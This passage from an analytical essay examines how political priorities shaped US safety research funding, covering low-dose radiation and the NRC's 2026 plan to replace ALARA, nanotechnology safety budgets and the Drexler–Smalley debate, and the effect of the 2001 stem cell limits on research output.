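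A study of those 10,000 people could not detect the five extra deaths. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, according to the NRC, so roughly 2,000 of the 10,000 would die of them without the extra dose, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 40. For the predicted excess to be twice the typical chance variation, a study would need about 2.6 million people who had all received 10 mSv, even if the researchers knew the normal death rate exactly. At 100 mSv, about 26,000 people would be enough, because a tenfold increase in dose cuts the number of people needed by a factor of a hundred.

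Even in a bigger study, if the exposed people smoked slightly more than everyone else, the effect of the extra smoking could easily outweigh a risk of one in 2,000. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most regulators follow, says the evidence from bomb survivors and similar groups gives the model "considerable, although not decisive" support. It thinks population studies alone generally can't establish the effects of doses of a few tens of millisieverts or less.

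The risk from low doses could be lower or higher than the straight line predicts. Cells repair damaged DNA, so there could be a threshold below which radiation does no harm. Some scientists even argue that low doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis.

Recent studies mostly support the model. *Low-Dose Radiation* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a review led by the National Cancer Institute. The review found that studies published since 2006 showed extra cancers at low doses, at rates compatible with those among atomic bomb survivors. A study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in three countries also linked low doses to leukaemia and solid cancers.

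### Who gains from which answer

If radiation is harmless below some threshold dose, nuclear companies have been spending money on unnecessary protection, and the Energy Department could spend less on cleaning up old weapons sites. If the risk is higher than the model predicts, opponents of nuclear power have a strong case for tighter limits.

Much of the argument is about the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle, which builds on the model. It requires plants to stay below the legal dose limit and also make reasonable efforts to reduce doses further. The American limit for workers is 50 mSv a year. GAO's *Low-Dose Radiation* (2017), an earlier audit, found that plants typically set their own limit at 40 percent of that, and that over 99 percent of the roughly 125,000 workers monitored in 2014 stayed below the lower limit.

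The nuclear industry thinks the regulation of very small radiation doses goes too far. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the World Nuclear Association complained of a "double standard", because regulators control such doses from nuclear plants but ignore those from food and airline flights. Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman, disagrees, and E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) quotes her as saying, "There is no safe level of radiation".

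Neither supporters nor opponents of nuclear power can be sure that research would help them. Supporters who fund a large study might get proof of a threshold, or they might get proof that exposure limits are too loose, a risk they don't take when they lobby for a weaker rule.

### Eighteen years of research

In 1998 a Senate committee told the Energy Department to determine the biological effects of low doses of radiation by 2008. The department's Office of Science set up the Low Dose Radiation Research Program, which spent an average of about $14 million a year, mostly on laboratory work with cells and animals. By March 2012 the program had produced 737 papers. Its discoveries included the bystander effect, in which cells show radiation damage even though no radiation has passed through them.

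Then its funding collapsed:

| Fiscal year | Energy Department, all low-dose research | The programme alone (estimate) | National Institutes of Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $32.6 million | about $16 million | $23.1 million |
| 2013 | $25.7 million | about $9 million | $18.3 million |
| 2014 | $20.6 million | about $4 million | $17.6 million |
| 2015 | $19.4 million | about $2 million | $17.5 million |
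| 2016 | $18.0 million | $1 million | $12.0 million |

The figures for the department and NIH come from GAO. The estimates assume that the department's other low-dose work, mainly long-running studies of people in Japan and Russia, cost $17 million every year. GAO says only that funding for that work was stable, so the smaller estimates could easily be off by a million dollars or more. The $1 million in 2016 was for closing the programme.

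### Was it cut for the climate?

In October 2014 the House of Representatives was considering a bill to give the programme a firm legal basis. Noelle Metting, who managed the programme, briefed congressional staff about it. That morning her supervisor had told her to remove a slide about using low-dose research to plan evacuations. She answered the staff's questions more fully than her managers wanted, and the department later dismissed her.

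*U.S. Department of Energy Misconduct Related to the Low Dose Radiation Research Program* (2016), a report by the House Science Committee's Republican majority staff, concluded that managers had retaliated against Metting and worked to kill the programme because it did not advance President Obama's climate plans. The best evidence is in the department's emails. Sharlene Weatherwax, who ran its biological and environmental research, wrote that the programme was "not directly related to administration priorities of climate or clean energy". Another official discussed using the briefing to "squash the prospects of Senate support" for the bill.

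Weatherwax also gave a scientific reason in the same email. She wrote that the programme had already produced enough results for the Environmental Protection Agency, which had said it needed no more research that would overturn its limits. In *Testimony of Associate Director Sharlene Weatherwax* (2016), she told the committee that more than $250 million of research had produced nothing definitive enough to revise the linear model. She said her office was moving towards bioenergy, environmental microbiology and the redesign of organisms.

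These accounts are easier to reconcile than either side suggested. Both describe officials moving money to subjects they considered more important. The emails show that the administration's priorities influenced those officials, but not that anyone was hostile to nuclear power or radiation safety. A political swing in favour of one technology can apparently take money from safety research on another, even if nobody condemns either technology.

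The budgets also suggest that climate policy explains only part of the decline. The largest cut came in fiscal 2013, which was mostly over when Obama announced his Climate Action Plan that June. NIH's spending on low-dose research fell by 48 percent between 2012 and 2016, slightly more than the Energy Department's, and NIH officials cited the automatic budget cuts of those years. But NIH kept funding the subject, whereas the Office of Science chose to stop.

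The department's advisers had given it some reason to continue the programme. In 2015 one advisory board recommended keeping a small programme, but warned that the results might not be conclusive. Accounts of a second committee's position differ. Physics Today's *House Science Committee chairman accuses DOE of retaliation against scientist* reports that in October 2016 the committee called for the programme to close, but according to GAO, its final report, dated that November, found that more research could reduce the uncertainty.

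The House committee was not neutral. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Don Beyer, a Democratic member, called the inquiry into Metting's treatment half-hearted and regarded the hearing as a pretext. He pointed out that the same committee had been intimidating government climate scientists. His objection is a good reason to doubt the committee's motives, but it doesn't account for the emails.

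### A smaller programme with different methods

*DOE's Termination of Low Dose Radiation Research Receives Bipartisan Pushback* (Thomas, 2017) reported that members of both parties in Congress supported the research. In 2018 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to restart its low-dose programme, and in 2020 it told the department to have the National Academies write a research plan.

That plan, the National Academies' *Leveraging Advances in Modern Science to Revitalize Low-Dose Radiation Research* (2022), called for $100 million a year for the first 10 to 15 years. From fiscal 2020 through 2023, the Office of Science spent $22.3 million, an average of about $5.6 million a year, or less than 6 percent of the recommended rate.

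The kind of research being funded had also changed. All of this money went to three national laboratories for a project on whether artificial intelligence could help explain the biology of low doses. GAO found that the project dealt only with cancer and was relevant to three of the National Academies' eleven research priorities. The project was a sensible choice for the department, which is good at large-scale computing, but computers can only suggest hypotheses from existing data. Researchers still have to test those hypotheses on cells, animals or people.

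Officials at the Office of Science told GAO that low-dose research was not a priority, partly because it might not lead to any change in the regulations. They had used similar reasoning in 2014. Because the standard seemed unlikely to change, the department wouldn't pay for much of the strong evidence that regulators would need to change it.

Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2022) reported that many people with a stake in the research thought the department had a conflict of interest because of its long history of making nuclear weapons and cleaning up after them. The AEC had a similar conflict when it both promoted reactors and paid for research on reactor accidents.

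The Department of Energy expanded the work a little, announcing $19.5 million for new low-dose projects that would combine biology with computing and last up to three years. The department said $11.7 million of this came from the fiscal 2024 budget and the rest depended on Congress.

### The 2025 order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on reforming the NRC. It set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. It also directed the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed dose limits instead. The order said the existing standards "lack sound scientific basis", as AIP reported, and made plants guard against radiation below natural levels.

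The Energy Department acted first, dropping ALARA from its own rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement. The law firm Pillsbury notes that one of the department's stated reasons was to reduce "economic and operational burdens."

The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls it potentially the most significant revision of these standards since 1991. The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which the required precautions increase as workers' doses get closer to the limit. It would keep the basic limits, but let some workers exceed the annual limit if their total over several years stayed low enough. It would also allow case-by-case exceptions to the limits for the public.

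The NRC removed the rule that followed from the linear model but kept the model itself, although the president had called the science behind it unsound. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, which opposes the change, points out that the agency confirmed the model's basic science.

The NRC had defended that rule only five years earlier, in 2021, when it rejected three petitions to drop the linear model and ALARA. The petitioners had argued in part that low doses were beneficial, but the NRC found no compelling evidence for that claim. It explained that ALARA required reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose. In 2026 the NRC says this description is still true, but that the rule is too subjective in practice and gives companies no clear stopping point. It also cites global competition in AI, which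 needs a lot of electricity, as one reason to act urgently.

McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". He expected little change at existing large reactors, but thought companies designing smaller ones could move faster. In mid-November, Beyond Nuclear International's *Reframing radiation exposure as a “benefit”* (2026) attacked the rule, still describing it as a proposal.

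### Changing the standard without settling the science

Most of the research money came long before the change of standard, and the research did not produce the evidence to justify that change. The programme ended nine years before Trump's order. The later $19.5 million award started with money from fiscal 2024, so the order can't have caused it. The NRC went from the order to a proposed rule in less than 14 months. A study of more than a million American radiation workers and veterans, which could help settle the question, began in the late 2000s and was still going in 2023.

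The Energy Department had hesitated to fund low-dose research because it thought the regulations were unlikely to change. Two years later, the president ordered regulators to reconsider them. This supports the worry that a government enthusiastic about a technology may change a safety standard without funding the research that would justify the change.

But the old standard also went beyond its evidence. When the NRC adopted it in 1991, the agency admitted that effects at very low doses were "not firmly established" and chose the linear model as a matter of policy. A later government can therefore fairly ask why it needs proof to assume less harm. Caution can also be dangerous. The Fukushima accident in 2011 caused no known immediate deaths from radiation, but according to the World Health Organization, moving thousands of people out of the area led to additional deaths.

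I find this reply strong against anyone who says that science requires ALARA.

It is weaker as a defence of the order, which said that the existing standards lacked a sound scientific basis. Recent studies of workers have strengthened the case for the linear model. Research can inform but not answer the separate question of how much to spend on avoiding a small and uncertain risk.

The cost of the research also makes the lack of it easier to defend. The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, less than a tenth of what the National Academies wanted to spend on research. Research on that scale would be poor value for this rule alone, unless cheaper and faster construction of new reactors turns out to be worth far more than the NRC could calculate. The case is stronger when it includes other decisions that depend on the same unknown risk, such as how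 thoroughly to clean up weapons sites, when to evacuate a town and how freely doctors should order scans.

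## Nanotechnology: safety research funded to prevent a public backlash

The American government began paying for nanotechnology safety research before most people had an opinion on the technology, whereas people had feared radiation for decades when the Energy Department dropped its low-dose programme. As late as 2007, seven in ten American adults had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology (Maynard, 2008, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*).

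Nanotechnology's promoters wanted to study its hazards before the public got angry, rather than defend finished products afterwards. They had in mind genetically modified crops, which American farmers adopted quickly in the late 1990s. European shoppers rejected the food, supermarkets took it off their shelves, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for several years.

### One name for two technologies

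In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would build things by placing reactive molecules one at a time. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler, and the copy could do the same, so manufacturing might become extremely cheap.

A machine that copies itself might also get out of control. Drexler gave the example of a machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. In ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, the population doubles 36 times, so one machine becomes 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Within two days the machines would weigh more than the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw material first. Drexler worried that some machines might use living things as raw material, an outcome that became known as "grey goo".

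The nanotechnology that industry developed consists mostly of very small particles, fibres and films, none of which can copy themselves. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), an audit for the Senate, defines the field as the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Sunscreen makers use titanium dioxide particles of this size because they absorb ultraviolet light but look clear, and other companies use tiny silver particles to kill bacteria.

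Nanomaterials raise a more ordinary safety question about what they do inside a body or a river. Making the particles in a powder a thousand times smaller in diameter gives each gram a thousand times as much surface to react with living cells. Shape matters too. Maynard compared a skillet with a knife, which are both mostly iron but need very different safety rules. By 2008 scientists knew that nanometre-sized particles could move along nerve cells. GAO cites animal studies in which some carbon nanotubes, tiny rolled-up sheets of carbon, scarred the lungs, although not every study found harm.

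After Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology," chemists and materials scientists used it for their own work. They benefited from the excitement about his machines but also had to deal with the fear of them.

### From Joy's essay to the call for a moratorium

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. It has no research budget of its own. Federal agencies decide what to spend on nanotechnology, and the initiative coordinates their work and adds up their spending, which was $464 million in fiscal 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*. GAO describes the initiative's purpose as speeding up the discovery, development and use of nanotechnology, which makes it very close to a promoting agency.

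In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy pointed out that building nuclear weapons takes rare materials and large installations. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need only knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident might do enormous damage. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. His article could not have prompted the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which was already under way, but his career made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology.

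In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian-based organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops under an earlier name, published *The Big Down*. The group asked governments for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until they had evaluated their effects on health, the environment and society.

The ETC Group also wrote about self-copying machines, but the moratorium it proposed was aimed at materials that companies were already making. The promoters therefore did not choose particles as the main hazard entirely by themselves, because their most prominent opponents were asking about particles too. Later opponents continued to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* reports that in 2014 a European Parliament committee backed a draft proposing a moratorium on nanomaterials in food.

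### Congress hears about robots and particles

On 9 April 2003 the House science committee, which was considering a bill to promote nanotechnology, held a hearing on the field's societal implications (House Committee on Science, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, was a sponsor of the bill but also wanted the best possible effort to assess risks to health and the environment, according to the summary *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). InternetNews' *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns* quotes his prediction that nanotechnology would be neither an "unalloyed boon" nor an "unmitigated disaster".

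Vicki Colvin directed a centre at Rice University in Texas that studied how nanomaterials affect living things. She told the committee that the swarms of hunting nanorobots in *Prey*, Michael Crichton's recent bestseller, were science fiction (Semiconductor Digest, 2003). According to an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, she testified about both the "wow" and the "yuck" of nanotechnology, and runaway nanorobots were not her most immediate concern. She gave genetically modified crops as an example of a technology that had gone from "wow" to "yuck".

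Her testimony contains most of the mechanism. She promoted the field, wanted early safety research on hazards that a laboratory could test, and described the robots as fiction. All of this was reasonable. Scientists could put particles into a mouse's lungs and compare it with a mouse that breathed clean air, but in 2003 no assembler existed to test.

The committee did hear about Drexler's machines. *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), testimony from the same hearing (reprinted on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil), warned that the effects of advanced nanotechnology might become the hardest issue for policymakers in the coming decades. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, proposed panels of ordinary citizens to consider the social and ethical questions, which he called a "modest proposal" in a note to the newsletter NetFuture. The final law included citizens' panels among the ways to consult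 the public.

### Smalley against Drexler

The most influential opponent of Drexler's ideas was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. Smalley had helped persuade Congress to fund the initiative. He argued against assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001, and he and Drexler debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003.

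Smalley called his first objection the "fat fingers" problem. To control a chemical reaction, a machine must control the atom it is placing and the other atoms around it. If each atom needs its own tiny arm, the arms won't fit, because they are made of atoms too. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom bonded to the arm firmly enough to be carried may not come off in the right place.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The ribosomes in cells already build proteins by joining smaller molecules in a programmed order, so molecular machines can make things. His machines would press reactive molecules together in chosen positions, much as a factory assembles parts.

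Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, which severely limits what they can make. Cells don't produce steel or silicon chips, for example. If Drexler's machines worked without water, Smalley said, Drexler needed to explain what chemistry they would use, because pushing two molecules together usually doesn't produce the desired reaction.

Neither man won the debate outright. Smalley had a good argument against machines with many fingers, but it doesn't rule out every other design. Drexler showed that some molecular machines can build some things, but he didn't show that one could build almost anything, including itself. The burden of proof was on him, and he had calculations but no working device.

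Smalley ended by leaving chemistry aside and accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". He had recently spoken to several hundred schoolchildren and read essays by some of them, and he was upset that many believed in self-copying nanorobots and feared them. Drexler had complained that Smalley's arguments were confusing the public discussion of real security risks.

### What the 2003 Act asked for

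Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. It authorised $3.7 billion over four years, according to InternetNews' *Bush Signs Nanotechnology Bill*.

Congress ordered a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used to manufacture materials and devices. Self-assembly means that molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as soap molecules do when they form a film. An earlier House version of the bill had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, which was Drexler's subject and the one in dispute. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) objected that, without a study of both the promise and the danger of molecular manufacturing, the country might one day be taken by surprise.

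The law's text, as GovInfo publishes it, also called for a study of the standards or strategies needed for responsible development. The first item on the study's list was "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices", and the second was the release of such machines. So although the two-word change looks like narrowing, Congress is unlikely to have been determined to remove Drexler's hazard from official discussion.

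An early Senate draft, also on GovInfo, described building "materials, machines, and devices" atom by atom, and a later version seems to strike out that passage. But the later version also strikes out the bill's title, which the final Act kept, so the senators were probably replacing the whole text rather than censoring the mention of machines.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, carried out the feasibility study. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), examined Drexler's type of manufacturing despite the wording of the law. It concluded that nobody could yet predict reliably how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The hazard received a hearing and one official review, but no safety research programme was set up to study it.

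### A rising share, then a falling one

*Environmental risks of nanotechnology* (Dunphy Guzman, 2006) examined federal spending on nanotechnology and the environment from 2000 to 2004 and found that more of it went to beneficial uses, such as cleaning up pollution, than to research on possible harm. Research on harm increased significantly in 2004, the year after the call for a moratorium, the hearing and the Act.

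That timing fits the fear of a backlash, but it also fits a simpler explanation: scientists had just begun to report that carbon nanotubes could damage the lungs of rodents, and more products were coming to market. The fear and these developments probably both mattered.

The table shows what happened next. EHS research is the official budget category for research on environmental, health and safety effects.

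| Fiscal year | Safety research | All nanotechnology research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about $38 million | $1,351 million | 2.8% |
| 2008 | $67.9 million | $1,554 million | 4.4% |
| 2010 | $90.2 million | $1,913 million | 4.7% |
| 2012 | $109.9 million | $1,857 million | 5.9% |
| 2013 | $115.1 million | $1,550 million | 7.4% |
| 2015 | $96.7 million | $1,496 million | 6.5% |
| 2023 | $52.9 million | $2,162 million | 2.4% |
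| 2024 | $53.9 million | $2,248 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $49.1 million | $2,122 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | $15.5 million | $1,449 million | 1.1% |

The 2006 safety figure comes from GAO, and the other figures up to 2015 come from the Congressional Research Service. The 2023 figures come from *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024), and the later ones from the *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). Both supplements are by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that oversees the initiative. The rows from these supplements use a newer category, "responsible development", which sounds broader than EHS research. If it is, spending on EHS research alone fell even further than the table suggests.

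Between 2006 and 2010, spending on safety research grew by a factor of about 2.4, while total spending grew by a factor of 1.4. Inflation explains little of the growth in safety spending, since GAO puts the 2006 figure at $43 million in 2010 prices. So the government raised safety's share of spending while it was enthusiastic about nanotechnology, the reverse of what the Atomic Energy Commission did with water-cooled reactors.

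Safety research's share of spending peaked in 2013 mainly because total spending fell. Safety funding grew by $5 million that year, while the total fell by $307 million. The Defense Department accounted for $256 million of that fall, according to Congressional Research Service figures. If the total had stayed at its 2012 level, the share would have been 6.2 percent.

From 2015 to 2023, safety spending fell by 45 percent while total nanotechnology spending rose by 44 percent. Part of the fall in safety's share could come from changes in what is counted as nanotechnology. The National Institutes of Health accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in the total, and the National Science and Technology Council admits that nanotechnology is now so common in research that it can be hard to say what belongs to it. Medical projects that once went under another name could make the total larger,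 but they can't explain why safety research shrank in dollars. The Environmental Protection Agency's spending on safety research fell especially far, from $17.6 million in 2010 to $4.2 million in 2023.

The decline could have happened because the backlash the promoters feared never came in the United States, so safety research lost its political use. Scientists could instead have answered the most pressing questions about common materials. In 2023 the president's science advisers recommended ending or substantially revising the 2003 Act because the field had matured. The decline also spans three presidencies, which makes it hard to link to any one political swing.

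The request for 2026 would be a much sharper change. It would cut the total by 32 percent from the 2025 estimate and "responsible development" by 68 percent, a larger proportion than any other category. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers, would go from $8 million to nothing. These cuts to safety research are part of a deep cut to civilian research in general. All nanotechnology research outside the Defense Department would fall by 40 percent, while the department's own spending would rise by 9 percent. Foundational research would fall by 27 percent, and education and workforce training, which nobody has accused of spreading fear about nanotechnology, would fall by 63 percent. These are only the president's proposals, and Congress sets the actual budgets.

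### What counts as safety research

The people adding up the safety budget were also promoting the technology, and outsiders soon questioned their totals. Andrew Maynard had helped coordinate the government's research on nanotechnology and workers' health before becoming chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington. In April 2008 he told Congress that the official figures were "highly misleading".

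In its 2008 safety strategy, the initiative had listed 246 projects that together received $68 million in 2006. Maynard's group read the published summaries and graded each project by how relevant it was to possible risks. It also kept its own, larger inventory, which included relevant projects that the government had missed. The results for the same year differ by a factor of five:

| Projects counted | Spending in 2006 | Share of all nanotechnology research |
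|---|---|---|
| All 246 on the government's list | $68 million | 5.0% |
| On that list, highly relevant to risk (62 projects) | $12.8 million | 0.9% |
| On that list, highly or substantially relevant | $28.9 million | 2.1% |
| In Maynard's inventory, highly relevant | $20.4 million | 1.5% |
| In Maynard's inventory, highly or substantially relevant | $37.8 million | 2.8% |

The last figure almost exactly matches the $38 million that the government reported in its annual budget documents. This suggests that the government calculated its budget figure more carefully than the $68 million in its strategy, but it doesn't prove the budget figure right, since the two counts could include different projects. Maynard accepted that all 246 projects had some relevance, but he complained that the government hadn't said how relevant they were or what each one cost, so nobody could check the total.

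His own headline comparison was also a little unfair. He told Congress that the United States had spent $13 million on highly relevant research while European countries had spent $24 million. With his fuller inventory, the American figure would have been about $20 million, closing most of the gap.

The U.S. government's National Nanotechnology Initiative *Fact Sheet* (2010) later claimed the opposite, that the United States spent more on this research than all other countries combined. It put U.S. spending at $254 million from 2005 to 2009, compared with roughly $100 million in Europe through 2010. Both sides took their European figures from a 2008 European Commission report. They disagreed mainly because Maynard graded projects by relevance, while the government used its official totals.

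GAO tried to settle the matter by examining each of 236 projects that seven agencies had reported as EHS research for 2010. It found that 43 of them, worth about $15 million, were not clearly about risk. Some used nanotechnology to clean up pollution, detect germs or take medical images. Nearly half of the 43 came from the National Science Foundation, whose officials said they had included projects with some relevance to safety, although the definition required safety to be the main purpose. Excluding the 43 projects lowers the safety share for 2010 from 4.7 percent to about 4 percent.

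This may not have been deliberate relabelling. GAO blamed a lack of detailed instructions, and some projects were hard to classify. A study of a new drug, for example, may test both whether it works and whether it is safe. Some errors also made the total too low, such as the omission from the 2010 figure of $8 million of safety research that the National Institutes of Health had paid for with economic stimulus money. Still, the White House science office benefited from a large total, so it had little reason to hurry to improve the instructions. GAO had asked for better ones in 2008, and the office had not issued any by February 2012.

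The errors probably don't undermine the upward trend. GAO's earlier audit found that 22 of 119 projects from 2006, or 18 percent, were in the wrong category, the same proportion as in 2010. If the misplaced projects took a similar share of the money in both years, the government overstated how much it spent on safety but not how fast that spending grew.

Maynard wanted at least 10 percent of the nanotechnology budget to go to safety, including $50 million a year for urgent questions from regulators and industry. A 2008 bill in Congress would have adopted the 10 percent target, but it never became law, and even the 2013 peak fell well short of the target. He argued largely in the promoters' own terms, warning that badly managed risks, "real and perceived", would undermine the technology. This was a good way to persuade a committee that wanted nanotechnology to succeed, but it works less well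 when a committee thinks the hazard is imaginary.

### Was grey goo left out for good reasons?

The safety money went to research on ordinary materials. GAO found that projects in 2010 most often studied carbon nanotubes, silver and titanium dioxide. Biologists at Asilomar had similarly narrowed their focus to laboratory accidents, but the hazard excluded from nanotechnology safety research was much more speculative than those excluded at Asilomar.

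The scientific case for leaving grey goo out of safety research is strong. Nobody has ever built an assembler. *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), a report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, found no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. Even Drexler moved away from the scenario that had made him famous. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need machines that copy themselves in the wild, and that making such machines would take deliberate and difficult work. They worried more about what people might build on purpose, especially weapons. Safety research had a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and workers were already breathing in nanotubes, so an official who chose lung studies over grey goo was surely right.

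The case that the exclusion was political rests on how it happened. Smalley and others said that assemblers were unlikely, but also that talking about them was frightening people, which would be a reason to keep quiet even if assemblers were possible. Smalley had founded a company to make carbon nanotubes, so he had a financial as well as a scientific interest in the public's opinion of the field. If the promoters were sure that molecular manufacturing was impossible, a single study confirming it would have been an inexpensive way to reassure everyone, but Congress asked about self-assembly instead.

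Researchers could study the hazard without an assembler. In 2000, Robert Freitas estimated how quickly self-copying machines could consume living things. He found that fast ones would give off enough heat for people to notice, and that machines slow enough to avoid this would need about twenty months. Anyone could check or challenge such calculations, and they cost very little compared with a toxicology programme.

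So the scientific reasons justify how officials divided the money, but not their treating the question as an embarrassment. Politics is probably why molecular machines received almost no research instead of a small effort. Drexler's supporters had asked for that research, so it counts as undone science, although the 2006 review shows that it was not entirely neglected.

The nanotechnology initiative also did less harm by ignoring the dangers of assemblers than it might have, because it had decided not to develop them and the government wasn't paying anyone else to. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, licensed ever larger reactors before it had tested their emergency cooling.

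## Stem cells and firearms: how far research moves when politics moves

Spending on nanotechnology safety fell across three presidencies, and the fall has several possible causes, so nobody can say how much of it was political. To measure the effect of politics, researchers need a political decision with a clear date and a comparable case that the decision did not affect. The 2001 American limits on stem cell funding come fairly close to meeting both conditions. A 1996 law on firearm research also has a clear date, but the best-known study of its effects uses a much weaker comparison.

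### The stem cell limits of 2001

In 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the more than 200 types of cell in the body. Scientists hoped to use them in new treatments, but extracting them meant destroying an embryo, and Congress had barred federal money from research that destroyed embryos. In August 2000 the Clinton administration decided that federal money could still pay for work on cells that others had extracted with private money. NIH invited proposals, but George W. Bush became president before it had awarded any grants, and his administration put the proposals on hold.

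Under a compromise Bush announced in August 2001, scientists could use federal money to study cell lines (stocks of cells that each come from one embryo) that already existed, but not to make or study new ones. States and private donors could pay for either. The policy gave the field its first federal money, so it was a cut only compared with what scientists had expected. But mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, and a scientist who also wanted to study new lines needed a separate laboratory. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, complained about the time this took. "I'm limiting my effort in this field," he said, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

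Most of this was not safety research. The case matters here because economists measured what happened to it.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) starts from 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells that NIH had listed just before Bush's decision. It counts the later papers that cited them, on the reasonable assumption that anyone building on the early work would have to cite it, and sorts those later papers by whether the main contact author worked in the United States or abroad.

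Other countries were catching up in many sciences, so the economists used the difference-in-differences method, making the same count for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. It was a good match because, like stem cell research, it took off in 1998, began largely in the United States, and spread abroad at a similar rate until 2001. Bush's policy did not affect it, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two subjects.

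An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose American and foreign laboratories each publish 100 papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells before 2001. A few years later, the foreign laboratories publish 200 on each, while the Americans publish 180 on RNA interference and 90 on stem cells. Judging by RNA interference, the Americans would probably have published about 180 stem cell papers without the policy, so their output is 50 percent lower than expected.

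American stem cell research was 51 percent below its expected level in 2001 and 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from chance, even though President Bush's policy stayed in force until President Obama reversed it in March 2009.

### How solid is the stem cell result?

The 2001 figure is hard to explain. Furman and colleagues say that a project takes about six months to a year to reach publication, so a decision in August could hardly have halved that year's papers. They point instead to uncertainty after the 2000 election. That is possible, but the result was not clear until December, which still leaves little time, so something else may have started the decline.

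The result also depends on the comparison. When the economists compared research on human embryonic stem cells with research on stem cells from adults or animals, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They preferred RNA interference as the comparison because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to the other kinds. But if many American scientists had switched, American work on the other kinds would have grown and the shortfall would have looked bigger. It looked smaller, which suggests that Americans were losing ground in stem cell research generally. The politics may have discouraged scientists from the whole field, or countries such as South Korea and Singapore may have been investing more in it.

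I therefore trust the direction of the result and the rough size of the shortfall in 2002 and 2003 more than any exact percentage. A comparison with ordinary papers from the same journals also shows a fall and then a recovery.

### Who made up the loss

Researchers at the 25 top-ranked American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other American institutions recovered only partly. Over the whole period, researchers at the top 25 averaged about 33 percent below the expected level, compared with about 46 percent below for the others. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell sharply in 2001 but not afterwards, probably because the foreign partners could get cells and money that the Americans could not.

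A rich university could turn to private donors. Harvard began raising private money soon after the 2001 decision and opened a stem cell institute in 2004. The institute gave out nearly $1.8 million in 2005 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Furman and colleagues think private funding across the field roughly matched public funding in these years.

State governments also promised money, but it came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey was the first state to fund projects, in December 2005, and in 2007 most of the money states had approved still had not reached researchers.

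Federal spending on human embryonic stem cells also rose under the same restrictions, from about $24 million in 2005 to $88 million in fiscal 2008, so private donors shouldn't get all the credit. Some scientists evidently decided that the approved lines were good enough, or at least better than nothing.

### Firearms: condemning the safety research itself

With firearms, politicians supported the product but condemned research into its dangers. In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, funded studies of gun injuries, some of which linked owning a gun to a higher risk of death. Gun rights groups saw the programme as a publicly funded campaign for gun control.

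In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also redirected $2.6 million of the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had been spending on firearm research, to other work.

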